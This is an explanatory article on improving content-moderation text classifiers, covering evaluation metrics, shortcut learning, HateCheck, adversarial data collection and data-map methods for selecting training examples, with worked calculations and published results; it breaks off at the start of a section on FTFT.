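# Data maps and adversarial examples for training text classifiers on hard cases, with the evidence from content moderation

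## Text classifiers in moderation and the examples they get wrong

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Social platforms and news sites use classifiers to help moderate what their users post. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, so their mistakes depend heavily on which examples they were trained on. Data maps and adversarial data collection are two ways of improving those examples. A data map sorts existing examples by how a model behaves on them during training. Adversarial data collection adds new examples, which people or machines write to make the current model fail. A moderation team needs to know whether either method makes a classifier more reliable on the text it has to classify in use.

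A moderation classifier usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and the site decides what to do with it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangements, in which a site with few resources may delete whatever scores above a chosen threshold, while a larger one may send borderline comments to a human moderator. Errors can either remove legitimate speech (over-moderation) or leave people exposed to abuse (under-moderation).

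### Fine-tuning a language model into a classifier

Most classifiers in this literature start from a pretrained language model, a neural network already trained to predict missing words in a very large body of text. RoBERTa, which Facebook's researchers released in 2019, is a common choice. Pretraining gives the network a lot of information about how words and sentences fit together, but none about any platform's rules. Engineers supply the rules through examples, in a step called fine-tuning. They add a small output layer that produces one score for each label, then continue training the network on labelled texts.

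Take the comment "My gay neighbours are moving out and I'll miss them", which an annotator has labelled "not hateful". The network turns the words into numbers, passes them through its layers and ends with two raw scores, say 0.6 for "hateful" and 0.0 for "not hateful". A function called softmax converts raw scores *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label) = e^z(label) / [e^z(hateful) + e^z(not hateful)]

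For the neighbour comment, this gives "not hateful" a probability of 1 / (e^0.6 + 1), or about 0.35. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the recorded label's probability, here about 1.04. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it falls towards 0. An optimisation algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it.

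The program repeats this for the whole training set, in small batches. One full pass is an epoch, and fine-tuning usually lasts only a few. The neighbour comment's probability might be 0.35 in the first epoch, 0.60 in the second and 0.85 in the third. For other comments, the probability never rises, or it swings up and down. A data map records the mean and spread of each example's probabilities across epochs.

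Large language models can now classify text without such training, by reading a written policy and applying it. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where policies change quickly, labelled samples are scarce and speed matters less. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still do better, and that the policy-reading model can be slow and expensive to run. These statements carry some weight because OpenAI is describing the limits of its own product. The choice of training examples still matters in practice because of these limits.

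### Counting errors

Suppose a classifier goes through 1,000 comments, of which 100 are hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Not hateful (900) | 30 | 870 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the recorded labels, here 930 out of 1,000, or 93%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hateful, 60 out of 90, or 67%. Recall is the share of hateful comments that the classifier flags, 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, 30 out of 900, or 3.3%. The false negative rate is the share of hateful comments that it misses, which is 100% minus recall, or 40%.

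The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low. It is 0.63 for the hateful class and 0.96 for the harmless class, and macro F1, the plain average of the two, is 0.80. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hateful comments and the share of harmless comments that the classifier gets right, which here gives 78%. Researchers prefer these averages because a classifier can score high on ordinary accuracy by getting only the more common class right. A program that flagged nothing would reach 90% accuracy on these comments but a macro F1 of only 0.47.

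All these figures except the class totals shift with the threshold. If the site raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, the classifier flags fewer comments, usually with better precision and worse recall. AUC, a measure that does not depend on the threshold, gives the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In their audit of five commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues found AUC generally higher than accuracy. Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, had an AUC of 83% on one dataset but an accuracy of 62%. Part of its trouble there probably lay in where the auditors drew the line and not in how it ranked the texts. (Perspective will not be available for much longer: Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.)

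### Shortcuts

A classifier can be accurate overall and still make many errors on one kind of text. Suppose 50 of the 900 harmless comments in the table mention gay people, and 20 of the 30 false positives are among those 50. The false positive rate is then 40% for those comments and 1.2% for the other 850, while overall accuracy is still 93%.

Such clusters of errors often come from shortcuts, or spurious cues, which are features that go along with a label in the training data without being the reason for it. For example, if most training comments that contain swearing are labelled "toxic", giving more weight to swear words lowers the loss, and the optimisation algorithm cannot distinguish this from lowering the loss by using the comment's meaning.

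Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a widely used collection of 86,000 English tweets, 32,000 of them toxic. Swear words had a correlation of 0.67 with the toxic label in that collection. The classifier reached 94.2% accuracy on test tweets, but it wrongly flagged 64.7% of the non-toxic tweets that contained swear words and 10.2% of the non-toxic tweets that mentioned a minority identity inoffensively. People also swear in friendship and for emphasis, and the classifier mostly failed to separate those uses from abuse.

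Classifiers learn to treat identity words as signs of abuse because abusive posts mention them so often. When Hartmann and colleagues selected sentences with neutral identity terms from HateXplain, a dataset of short human-written posts, 85% of them were labelled "hate speech". A classifier that treats "gay" or "Muslim" as a warning sign will therefore be right most of the time on such data, but it will misclassify a harmless comment about a gay or Muslim neighbour.

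The same reliance on surface words makes classifiers miss hateful statements. ToxiGen is a largely machine-written dataset that pairs hateful statements that avoid slurs with harmless ones. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues also masked words and measured how the score changed, to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. Words such as "lucky" and "health" made hateful statements more likely to be judged harmless. They acknowledge that machine-written text is weaker evidence than real posts, but Perspective also missed 55% of the hateful items in a second dataset, which consists of real posts and contains much implicit hate.

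### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar text

Researchers commonly test a classifier on a random part of the dataset that they set aside before training. This is an in-distribution test, because the training and test texts come from the same source. It measures only how well the classifier will do on more texts like those it was trained on. Any shortcut that works on the training texts also works on the test texts, so relying on it raises the score. The 94.2% that Zhou and colleagues report is an in-distribution figure.

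An out-of-distribution test uses data collected independently of the training data, such as posts from another platform, period or group of authors, or posts found in another way. Zhou and colleagues ran two such tests. The first used 3,000 sentences that other researchers had written by hand, 300 of them toxic but with hardly any swearing. Every model they tried did poorly at finding the toxic ones. The second used 12,000 tweets whose authors had stated their race. The ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% by white authors. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so interpreting the gap as bias requires assuming that both groups write toxic tweets equally often, an assumption the researchers state.

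The two sorts of test are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Hartmann and colleagues recount that a handful of users wrote most of the racist and sexist posts in one well-known hate speech dataset. A random split of such data puts the same people in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by recognising their habits. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, also cite several studies in which systems trained on Twitter missed hate on Gab, a smaller network.

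### HateCheck

Unlike an out-of-distribution score, a functional test suite can show which ability a classifier lacks, because it groups short cases by the ability each one checks. HateCheck, the main suite for hate speech, has 3,728 English cases for 29 functional tests, which were chosen through a review of earlier research and interviews with people from civil society organisations. Annotators checked the labels. Some tests contain hate in a particular form, for instance with profanity or with a slur broken up by added spaces. Others contain harmless text that shares words with hate, such as a neutral statement about a group, a slur that its targets have reclaimed, or counter-speech, where someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Many cases come from templates in which only the name of the group changes. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages, with up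 to 27 tests in each.

Error rates can vary widely between types of test case. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the language model Llama-3, working from definitions without task-specific training, misclassified 94% of the cases that quote hate in order to oppose it, but only 8% of neutral statements about a group. Newer models do far better on such quotations. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models in September 2026, and one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, misclassified 27 of 173, or 16%.

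About 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, whereas hateful posts are rare on real platforms. A program that flagged everything would score 69% accuracy on the suite. Even a high balanced score is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform in live use, because the suite can only expose weaknesses that its makers thought to test. Failing the negation test shows that a classifier mishandles negation, but passing it shows only that the classifier can handle the test's short, clear sentences. It might still misjudge a sarcastic reply in a long thread or a post in a dialect that the suite does not cover.

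Wang and Song tested four models that all exceeded 0.95 balanced accuracy and found that some missed hate against women more often than hate against other groups. They used the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in identically for seven groups, and compared each model's errors on women with its average errors on the other six. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's own definition of hate, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not produce a statistically significant improvement. All four models come from providers based in China, so the finding may not apply to other models.

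A failed case can also reflect a disagreement over definitions. All four models got the same 26 cases wrong, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of targets outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these "not hateful" because they don't attack a protected group, but a site that also bans personal abuse would need to flag them.

### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

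In much of machine learning, an adversarial example is an existing input with a small edit that changes the model's answer but not the correct one. A program can make such edits to text by misspelling a word, replacing letters with digits, removing the space between two words, or appending an irrelevant word. Vidgen and colleagues cite earlier work in which these edits led detectors to miss hate. The edited text keeps the original's correct label, so nobody needs to label it again.

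In adversarial data collection, an adversarial example is new text that a person writes to fool a particular model. Vidgen and colleagues asked trained annotators to write such text, which produced DynaHate, a dataset of about 41,000 entries. The writer can use irony, an unusual insult or a harmless sentence full of alarming words. Because the text is new, it has no existing label, so other people must check whether the model or the writer was wrong.

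Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of the hateful texts that the commercial services had missed. They attributed between 0% and 3% of each service's misses to spelling variations and between 19% and 28% to implicit hate, so a classifier that handled every misspelling correctly would have caught few of those texts. Their datasets were not collections of attempts to evade a filter, so the spelling figure may understate the problem on a site where users are trying to evade one.

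### Choosing examples or adding them

Developers can respond to these failures by choosing more carefully among the examples they already have. A data map helps by showing which examples the model's predictions fluctuate on during training, and which it consistently classifies differently from the recorded label. Selection takes little extra work because the examples are already labelled, but it cannot add kinds of comments that the training data lacks, which might include affectionate remarks about gay neighbours.

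Developers can instead have people or text generators write new examples that the current model gets wrong. This can fill the gap directly, but writing the examples and checking their labels costs money, and the new comments may resemble what an annotator can think up more than what users post.

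## How a data map is computed and read

A data map comes from a single training run on the whole dataset. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues introduced the method in *Dataset Cartography* (2020) and tried it on four large English datasets, none of them about moderation. The task in WinoGrande is to choose which of two words fills a gap in a sentence. In SNLI and MultiNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each dataset for five or six epochs.

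### Three numbers for each example

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the training examples, in a new random order each epoch.
2. After each epoch, note the probability that the model gives to each example's recorded label.
3. At the end, calculate the mean of these probabilities, their standard deviation, and the fraction of epochs in which the model predicted the recorded label.
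4. Plot every example, with the standard deviation on the horizontal axis and the mean on the vertical one, or rank the examples by either number.

If *p*₁ to *p*_E are an example's probabilities after each of E epochs, then:

confidence: μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability: σ = √{ [(p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E }

correctness = (number of epochs in which the model predicts the recorded label) / E

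All three measures depend on the recorded label, even when it is wrong. If the model gives a comment a 0.95 probability of being harmless, but an annotator recorded it as hateful, the formulas use 0.05.

The three comments below and their probabilities over five epochs are invented. With two labels, the model predicts the recorded label whenever that label's probability is above 0.5.

| Comment | Recorded label | Probability of that label | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
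|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good luck to your team on Saturday" | not hateful | 0.85, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 of 5 |
| "That's just what you'd expect from them" | hateful | 0.20, 0.70, 0.35, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 3 of 5 |
| "Thanks for the recipe" | hateful | 0.05, 0.04, 0.08, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 of 5 |

For the comment about "them", the probabilities add up to 2.60, so the mean is 0.52. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.243. Dividing by 5 gives a variance of 0.0486, whose square root is 0.22.

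The good-luck comment goes in the top left of the map, among the easy-to-learn examples. The recipe comment goes in the bottom left, among the hard-to-learn ones, where wrong labels are common. The comment about "them" goes on the right, among the ambiguous ones.

The word "ambiguous" can mislead, because variability ignores the order of the probabilities. An ambiguous example may be one on which the predictions go back and forth, or one that the model learns late. The comment about the gay neighbours, whose probability rose from 0.35 to 0.60 to 0.85 over three epochs, has a confidence of 0.60 and a variability of 0.20. That puts it close to the comment about "them" on the map, although its probability never fell. *FTFT* (Du, Gatt and Nguyen, 2023) reports late learning in the tenth of MultiNLI with the lowest confidence. In capable models, the median probability for these examples rose gradually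 through training, while the median for the other nine-tenths was already high after one epoch.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also propose that variability measures the model's uncertainty. They tested this on WinoGrande using an established estimate of uncertainty, which comes from switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its predictions change. This estimate had a correlation of about 0.39 with variability and 0.45 with confidence. Both are modest, though the two sets of measurements came from models with slightly different training data, which may have lowered the correlations.

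### Why the map is curved

The points on a data map form a curve that bulges to the right in the middle. Part of this shape is arithmetic and would appear with any data. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the probability itself, and the mean of the squares is never larger than μ. The variance equals the mean of the squares minus μ². Therefore:

σ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

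At a confidence of 0.5, the variance can be at most 0.25, so variability can be at most 0.5. The maximum variability falls to 0.22 at a confidence of 0.95 and to 0.10 at 0.99. Rearranging the inequality gives σ² + (μ − ½)² ≤ ¼, so every point must lie within a half-circle of radius ½. The top right and bottom right corners of the map are therefore empty for any dataset.

Where the points fall inside the half-circle gives information about the dataset. An example whose probability stayed at 0.5 throughout training would have a variability of zero and lie on the left edge, halfway up. Swayamdipta and colleagues found fewer examples near that spot in QNLI than in their other datasets. They also found the hard-to-learn corner much emptier for WinoGrande than for SNLI, and suggest this may be because WinoGrande's makers checked its labels rigorously.

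### Cutting the map into regions

The map has no natural borders between its regions, so Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the examples and took a fixed share for training. The ambiguous subset was the 33% with the highest variability, and the hard-to-learn subset was the 33% with the lowest confidence. Du and colleagues use the same rule and call everything outside both subsets easy.

Selecting a fixed share of the examples gives a hard-to-learn subset of the same size however clean the data is. WinoGrande has 40,399 training examples, so its subset contains about 13,300, even though few examples lie in the hard-to-learn corner of the map. If 8,000 of 10,000 comments have a confidence above 0.9, the lowest 3,300 include 1,300 of those, which the model learned with little trouble. Identifying the hard examples therefore requires looking at the confidence values as well as the ranks.

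The two subsets can also overlap. The hard-to-learn corner has low confidence and low variability, but the ranking rule uses only confidence, so a comment with a confidence of 0.30 and a variability of 0.35 may well qualify for both. Du and colleagues report how many examples each model leaves as easy, from which the overlap can be calculated. If two subsets of 33% did not overlap, 34% of the data would remain as easy. RoBERTa-large left 64.24% of MultiNLI, so the subsets must have shared about 30% of all examples, or 92% of each subset. The table gives the same calculation for other cut-offs, for a very small model called TinyBERT, and for CAD, a collection of Reddit posts labelled for abuse.

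| Model and data | Overlap at a 10% cut | At 25% | At 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 57% | 86% | 92% |
| RoBERTa-large, CAD | 86% | 93% | 93% |
| TinyBERT, MultiNLI | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| TinyBERT, CAD | 19% | 62% | 73% |

At the usual cut, a strong model's "ambiguous" and "hard-to-learn" subsets thus share more than 90% of their texts, so an experiment that trains one classifier on each is comparing nearly identical training sets. This probably also applies to the MultiNLI experiments of Swayamdipta and colleagues, who trained the same model for the same number of epochs. The overlap is smaller at a 10% cut, partly because an example with a confidence near zero cannot have a high variability.

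### Changing the seed, the model or the number of epochs

Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed determines the random choices. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on WinoGrande with five different seeds and compared the maps. For both confidence and variability, the average correlation between runs was 0.75 or higher. The overall ranking is therefore fairly stable, but examples near a cut-off can still fall on different sides of it in different runs. A team that plans to delete or relabel individual comments would do better to average several maps.

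Changing the model has a larger effect. Maps from different models look alike, but the same example can fall in different regions. The regions were less distinct when Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped SNLI with older, weaker kinds of model.

Du and colleagues explain why a model can be too weak to produce a useful map. TinyBERT needs several epochs to learn simple examples, so their probabilities climb slowly and their variability is high. It never learns the difficult ones, whose probabilities stay close to zero. Its ambiguous subset therefore consists largely of simple texts, which a stronger model would have learned in the first epoch. This also explains TinyBERT's small overlap on MultiNLI. The choice of model matters less among reasonably capable ones. The ambiguous subsets from different sizes of DeBERTaV3 agreed only slightly less than those from two seeds of the same size, so drawing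 the map with a smaller model can save computation.

The number of epochs matters because large networks can eventually memorise even examples that contradict the rest of the data. Suppose training on the recipe comment continued for five more epochs, and the probability of its recorded label went to 0.30, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97. Over all ten epochs, its confidence would be 0.41 and its variability 0.39. The comment would have moved from the hard-to-learn corner to the far right of the map with no change to its text or label. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that stopping early on WinoGrande gave variability values that correlated well with those from full training, but their full training lasted only six epochs, so the result does not cover much longer runs.

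### Scores that also follow the model through training

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) propose another measure of an example's difficulty, the number of forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs whenever the network misclassifies an example that it classified correctly the previous time the example came up in training. For sorting, they treat examples that the network never gets right as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. In their experiments on images, the counts were stable, with an average correlation of 0.89 between seeds and 0.98 between totals over five seeds.

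Forgetting events are a cruder measure for fine-tuned text classifiers, because an example can have at most two in five epochs, so most examples are tied. The count also differs from a data map on examples learned late. The model got the neighbour comment wrong once and then always got it right, so the comment has no forgetting events and ranks alongside the good-luck comment, whereas by variability it ranks alongside the comment about "them".

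The area under the margin uses the raw scores that the network produces before softmax. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, subtract the highest raw score of any other label from the raw score of the recorded label, then average the result over epochs:

AUM = (1/E) × Σ [z(recorded label) − highest other z]

With two labels, the difference in each epoch equals ln[p / (1 − p)], so the same probabilities are enough to calculate it. The average usually ranks examples in much the same order as confidence, but the two can disagree when probabilities come close to 0 or 1, where a large change in raw scores hardly moves the probability. For example, one comment might have a probability of 0.01 after the first epoch and 0.999 after each of the next four, while another stays at 0.85 throughout. The steady comment ranks as easier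 by confidence (0.85 against 0.80) but harder by area under the margin (1.7 against 4.6).

Pleiss and colleagues designed their score to find wrong labels, and they replace the fixed share with a cut-off taken from the data. They assign a random sample of training examples to an invented extra class, so that every label in the sample is wrong. They then flag any other example that scores no higher than the sample's 99th percentile. To limit memorisation, they stop before training would normally switch to smaller weight changes. They use a second run with a different sample to check the examples they had reassigned. They tested the method on images, and it may suit moderation data less well because the sample takes up 1/(*c* + 1) of a dataset with *c* classes. That is an eleventh of the data for ten kinds of image, but a third for comments labelled as either hateful or not.

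Error-norm scores can be calculated at a single point in training. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) measure the distance between the model's probabilities and the recorded label, written as 1 for that label and 0 for the others. They do this early in training, for example after epoch 10 on a set of small photographs. With two labels, the distance is √2 × (1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the recorded label. In one test, they kept the highest-scoring half of the photographs and compared versions of their scores with and without the recorded label. Only versions that used the label did significantly better than keeping a random half. They also proposed a second score, based on how strongly an example would change the network's weights. A replication, *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), confirmed the paper's results overall,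 but not those for the second score when calculated before any training.

Applied to the invented comments, the scores come out as follows.

| Comment | Confidence | Forgetting events | Area under the margin | Error norm, epoch 1 | Error norm, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good luck | 0.95 | 0 | 3.33 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Neighbours | 0.60 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| "Them" | 0.52 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
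| Recipe | 0.06 | never learned | −2.78 | 1.34 | 1.36 |

The comment about "them" looks harder than the neighbour comment after one epoch and easier after two. Measuring difficulty at only one point in training takes little compute, but if an example's probability fluctuates, the result depends on which point the researcher chooses.

### Scores from examples the model has not trained on

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes examples whose labels a simple classifier can easily predict after training on other examples. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, first fine-tune RoBERTa on a random tenth of the dataset and set that tenth aside. They use the fine-tuned model to turn every remaining text into a list of numbers. They then split the data at random many times, each time training a linear classifier on one part and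 testing it on the other. An example's predictability is the share of times its label was predicted correctly when it was in the test part. They delete a batch of the most predictable examples, recalculate the scores on what is left and repeat. On SNLI, this reduced about 550,000 examples to 182,000.

(The "adversarial" in the name refers to removing examples that a model finds easy. Nobody writes new ones.)

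No AFLite classifier trains on the example it is scoring, so memorisation cannot raise the score. An unusual but correctly labelled comment might reach a probability of 0.95 by the third epoch of ordinary training, which would give it a fairly high confidence, yet have low predictability in AFLite. The recipe comment would probably also score low, so AFLite would keep it, whereas someone selecting a small set of examples by high variability would drop it. AFLite's scores also change as it deletes examples, so a comment that is predictable when the data contains fifty similar ones may stop being predictable once most of them are gone.

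Pointwise usable information, or PVI, compares what a model can predict with and without the text. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tune one model normally and a second on the labels alone, with an empty string in place of every text. The second model can learn only how common each label is. For an example that neither model has trained on:

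PVI = log₂ p(label, given the text) − log₂ p(label, given an empty string)

PVI is measured in bits, and a higher value means an easier example. On SNLI, PVI closely follows the confidence axis of a data map, but the two can differ where one label is rare. Suppose 10% of comments are hateful, and in every epoch the normal model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8 for one hateful comment and one harmless comment. Both then have a confidence of 0.8. The PVI of the hateful comment is log₂(0.8 / 0.1), or 3 bits. For the harmless one it is log₂(0.8 / 0.9), or about −0.17 bits, because always giving "harmless" a probability of 0.9 would have done better. PVI would therefore rank many correctly classified harmless comments as harder than hateful ones with the same confidence, which matters for moderation data, where hateful posts are usually the minority.

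PVI describes one state of the model, so it cannot distinguish examples whose predictions fluctuate during training from those whose predictions stay steady. Its values are quite stable across seeds and models when the text contains a lot of usable information. On SNLI, correlations were between 0.88 and 0.90 for runs with different seeds and above 0.80 for different models. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from which the models could extract less information, correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. How much difficulty depends on the text rather than the model seems to vary between datasets.

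Ethayarajh and colleagues also used the measure to study why a hate speech dataset was easy for a model called BERT. The posts contained an average of 0.724 bits of usable information about their labels. When the researchers removed every word except 50 potentially offensive ones, 0.490 bits remained, or about two-thirds. A data map of such a dataset would probably place many posts in the easy-to-learn corner because they contain a slur, including harmless posts that annotators had consistently labelled as offensive because of the slur. High confidence shows that the recorded label fits a pattern in the training data, but that pattern may be a shortcut that fails on other text.

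## Experiments that train only on easy, ambiguous or hard-to-learn examples

A classifier trained on only the most ambiguous third of its data can do slightly better on unfamiliar text than one trained on all of it. Swayamdipta and colleagues found gains of about two percentage points on four general language datasets. Later experiments with newer models have mostly found smaller gains or none. Some found large losses, either because the map was made using a weak model or because the selection left too few training examples.

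### The 2020 experiments

Swayamdipta and colleagues selected a third of the examples from each of their data maps and trained a fresh copy of RoBERTa-large on only those examples. They chose a new learning rate for each subset and ran each experiment with three random seeds. The ambiguous third is the same size as a random third, so comparing the two shows whether the choice of examples matters. Comparing the ambiguous third with the full dataset shows whether a developer would gain anything by discarding the rest.

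For WinoGrande, the out-of-distribution test was the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar questions. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

| Training data | WinoGrande (in-distribution) | Winograd Schema Challenge (out-of-distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Most forgetting events | 75.5 | 84.8 |
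| Selected by AFLite | 76.8 | 86.6 |
| Lowest confidence (hard-to-learn) | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Highest variability (ambiguous) | 78.7 | 87.6 |

The older set has only 424 questions, so the rise from 86.0% to 87.6% amounts to about seven more correct answers. A score near 87% on so few questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, as large as the gain itself. (The comparison is somewhat more precise than that, because all the models answered the same questions.)

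The in-distribution advantage over a random third is larger, at 5.4 points, but the WinoGrande test is unusual because the dataset's makers had used AFLite to remove predictable questions from the evaluation data. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on unfiltered examples. The filtering explains why the models scored lower on WinoGrande than on the out-of-distribution dataset. It may also mean that training on difficult examples helps more on this test than it would on an ordinary random split.

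The other three datasets gave similar results. The out-of-distribution test for SNLI and MultiNLI was a set of 1,105 hand-crafted sentence pairs. For QNLI, it was Adversarial SQuAD, in which researchers had added misleading sentences to the passages.

| Training data | SNLI in / out | MultiNLI in / out | QNLI in / out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 92.0 / 61.8 | 90.2 / 65.0 | 93.7 / 81.7 |
| Random third | 91.3 / 60.4 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 92.7 / 78.3 |
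| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8 / 62.0 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 / 63.5 | 90.1 / 66.9 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three seeds, which favours the method whose scores vary more. On average, the best of three normally distributed scores is about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. On the Winograd questions, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for the ambiguous third and 0.1 for the full dataset. Similar spreads on SNLI and MultiNLI would account for about 0.4 points of the gains of 1.7 and 1.9 points. The QNLI result is the most reliable of the four, because it is a mean over seeds and the test has 5,324 items. Its gain of 2.2 points is about 117 more correct answers.

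Models trained on a random third of SNLI or MultiNLI also did nearly as well on familiar text as models trained on the whole dataset. These datasets contain so many similar examples that discarding any two-thirds of them lowers performance only slightly. Discarding that much of a smaller or more varied dataset may do more harm.

### When the subset is too small

Swayamdipta and colleagues also varied the size of the ambiguous subset of WinoGrande. RoBERTa-large learned well from the most ambiguous 25% or more, but with 17% or less it did no better than chance, even after several restarts. A shortage of data cannot fully explain this failure, because 17% is still about 6,900 examples, and the model trained successfully on random subsets of similar and smaller sizes until they shrank to 1%.

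Training probably failed because these examples were ambiguous for a model that was also learning from all the others. The model may have needed the simple examples to learn the basic patterns of the task before it could make progress on the difficult ones. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset, about 690 examples, with easy-to-learn ones was enough to make training work again. In-distribution accuracy then exceeded that of a random subset of the same size, but replacing too many examples lowered it again. Out-of-distribution accuracy, which selecting ambiguous examples was meant to improve, was no better than with random examples and sometimes worse.

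Sar-Shalom and Schwartz (2023), in *Curating Datasets for Better Performance with Example Training Dynamics*, repeated the 33% selection with DeBERTa-large, a later model, and saw a similar failure on their smallest dataset, BoolQ. Accuracy was 87.0% after training on all 9,427 yes/no questions and 63.8% after training on the ambiguous third, about 3,100 questions. On five other datasets, changes in in-distribution accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 4.3. Across eight out-of-distribution tests, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points, with six gains, one loss of 3.4 points and one result that hardly changed.

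A moderation team that made the same selection from 10,000 labelled comments would keep 3,300, about as many as in the BoolQ experiment. The minimum safe number of examples will differ between tasks, so the team would also need to train on a random third to check whether the selection had made the classifier worse.

### When a different model draws the map

The model used to draw the map (the reference model) can differ from the model that the developer finally trains (the main model). Du and colleagues tested several reference models, each time selecting the 33% of MultiNLI with the highest variability. They then trained DeBERTaV3-large on each selection and tested it on Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote in three rounds to fool earlier models. The last column shows its average accuracy over the three rounds.

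| Reference model | Its own accuracy on MultiNLI | Main model on MultiNLI | Main model on Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all examples) | – | 91.2 | 49.0 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 91.2 | 90.9 | 49.0 |
| DeBERTaV3-small | 87.8 | 90.8 | 49.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.9 | 90.3 | 50.2 |
| ELECTRA-base | 88.5 | 90.3 | 50.3 |
| BERT-large | 86.3 | 89.4 | 51.8 |
| ELECTRA-small | 82.1 | 90.8 | 42.6 |
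| TinyBERT | 67.3 | 89.3 | 36.8 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues had trained RoBERTa-large using its own map, but DeBERTaV3-large gained nothing from the same arrangement. With BERT-large as the reference model, DeBERTaV3-large gained 2.1 to 3.5 points in each round but lost 1.8 points on MultiNLI. Du and colleagues suggest that a somewhat less capable model may identify difficult examples better because it memorises less of the training data. This fits the BERT-large result, but they did not measure memorisation, and DeBERTaV3-small, which was also less capable, brought almost no gain as the reference model.

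Selecting training examples with maps from ELECTRA-small and TinyBERT hurt the main model. The "ambiguous" subsets of such weak models consist largely of simple texts, from which the main model can still learn MultiNLI well enough. With ELECTRA-small's selection, it scored 90.8% on MultiNLI, but its accuracy on Adversarial NLI fell by more than six points. An ordinary validation test would not have revealed that drop.

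Developers can check for the problem before they train the main model by looking at the share of examples the reference model leaves as easy. At the 33% cut, the successful reference models for which Du and colleagues give figures left 62% to 64% of MultiNLI as easy, while ELECTRA-small left 47% and TinyBERT 38%. These two also gave the worst results on Adversarial NLI when ELECTRA-large was the main model, which suggests that their maps were at fault. Du and colleagues describe the share of easy examples as a rough guide and have not established a cut-off for other datasets.

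A small experiment with SNLI may show a related problem. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022) used DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, both to build the map and for the final training. Training on the ambiguous third gave 88.9% accuracy on SNLI's own test set, compared with 87.9% for a random third and 89.8% for all the data. Training on the hard-to-learn third gave only 58.6%, whereas RoBERTa-large had reached 91.8% with its own hard-to-learn third. A subset that was half hard-to-learn and half ambiguous examples did even worse, at 40.2%.

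Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect that wrong labels were part of the cause. DistilRoBERTa's weakness may also matter, because a weak model's hard-to-learn subset can consist mainly of examples it never learned. The experiment is weak evidence. Bishnu and Gondoputro report no repeated runs, and the SNLI test set, which they call out-of-distribution, comes from the same source as the training data.

### FTFT, a cheaper procedure

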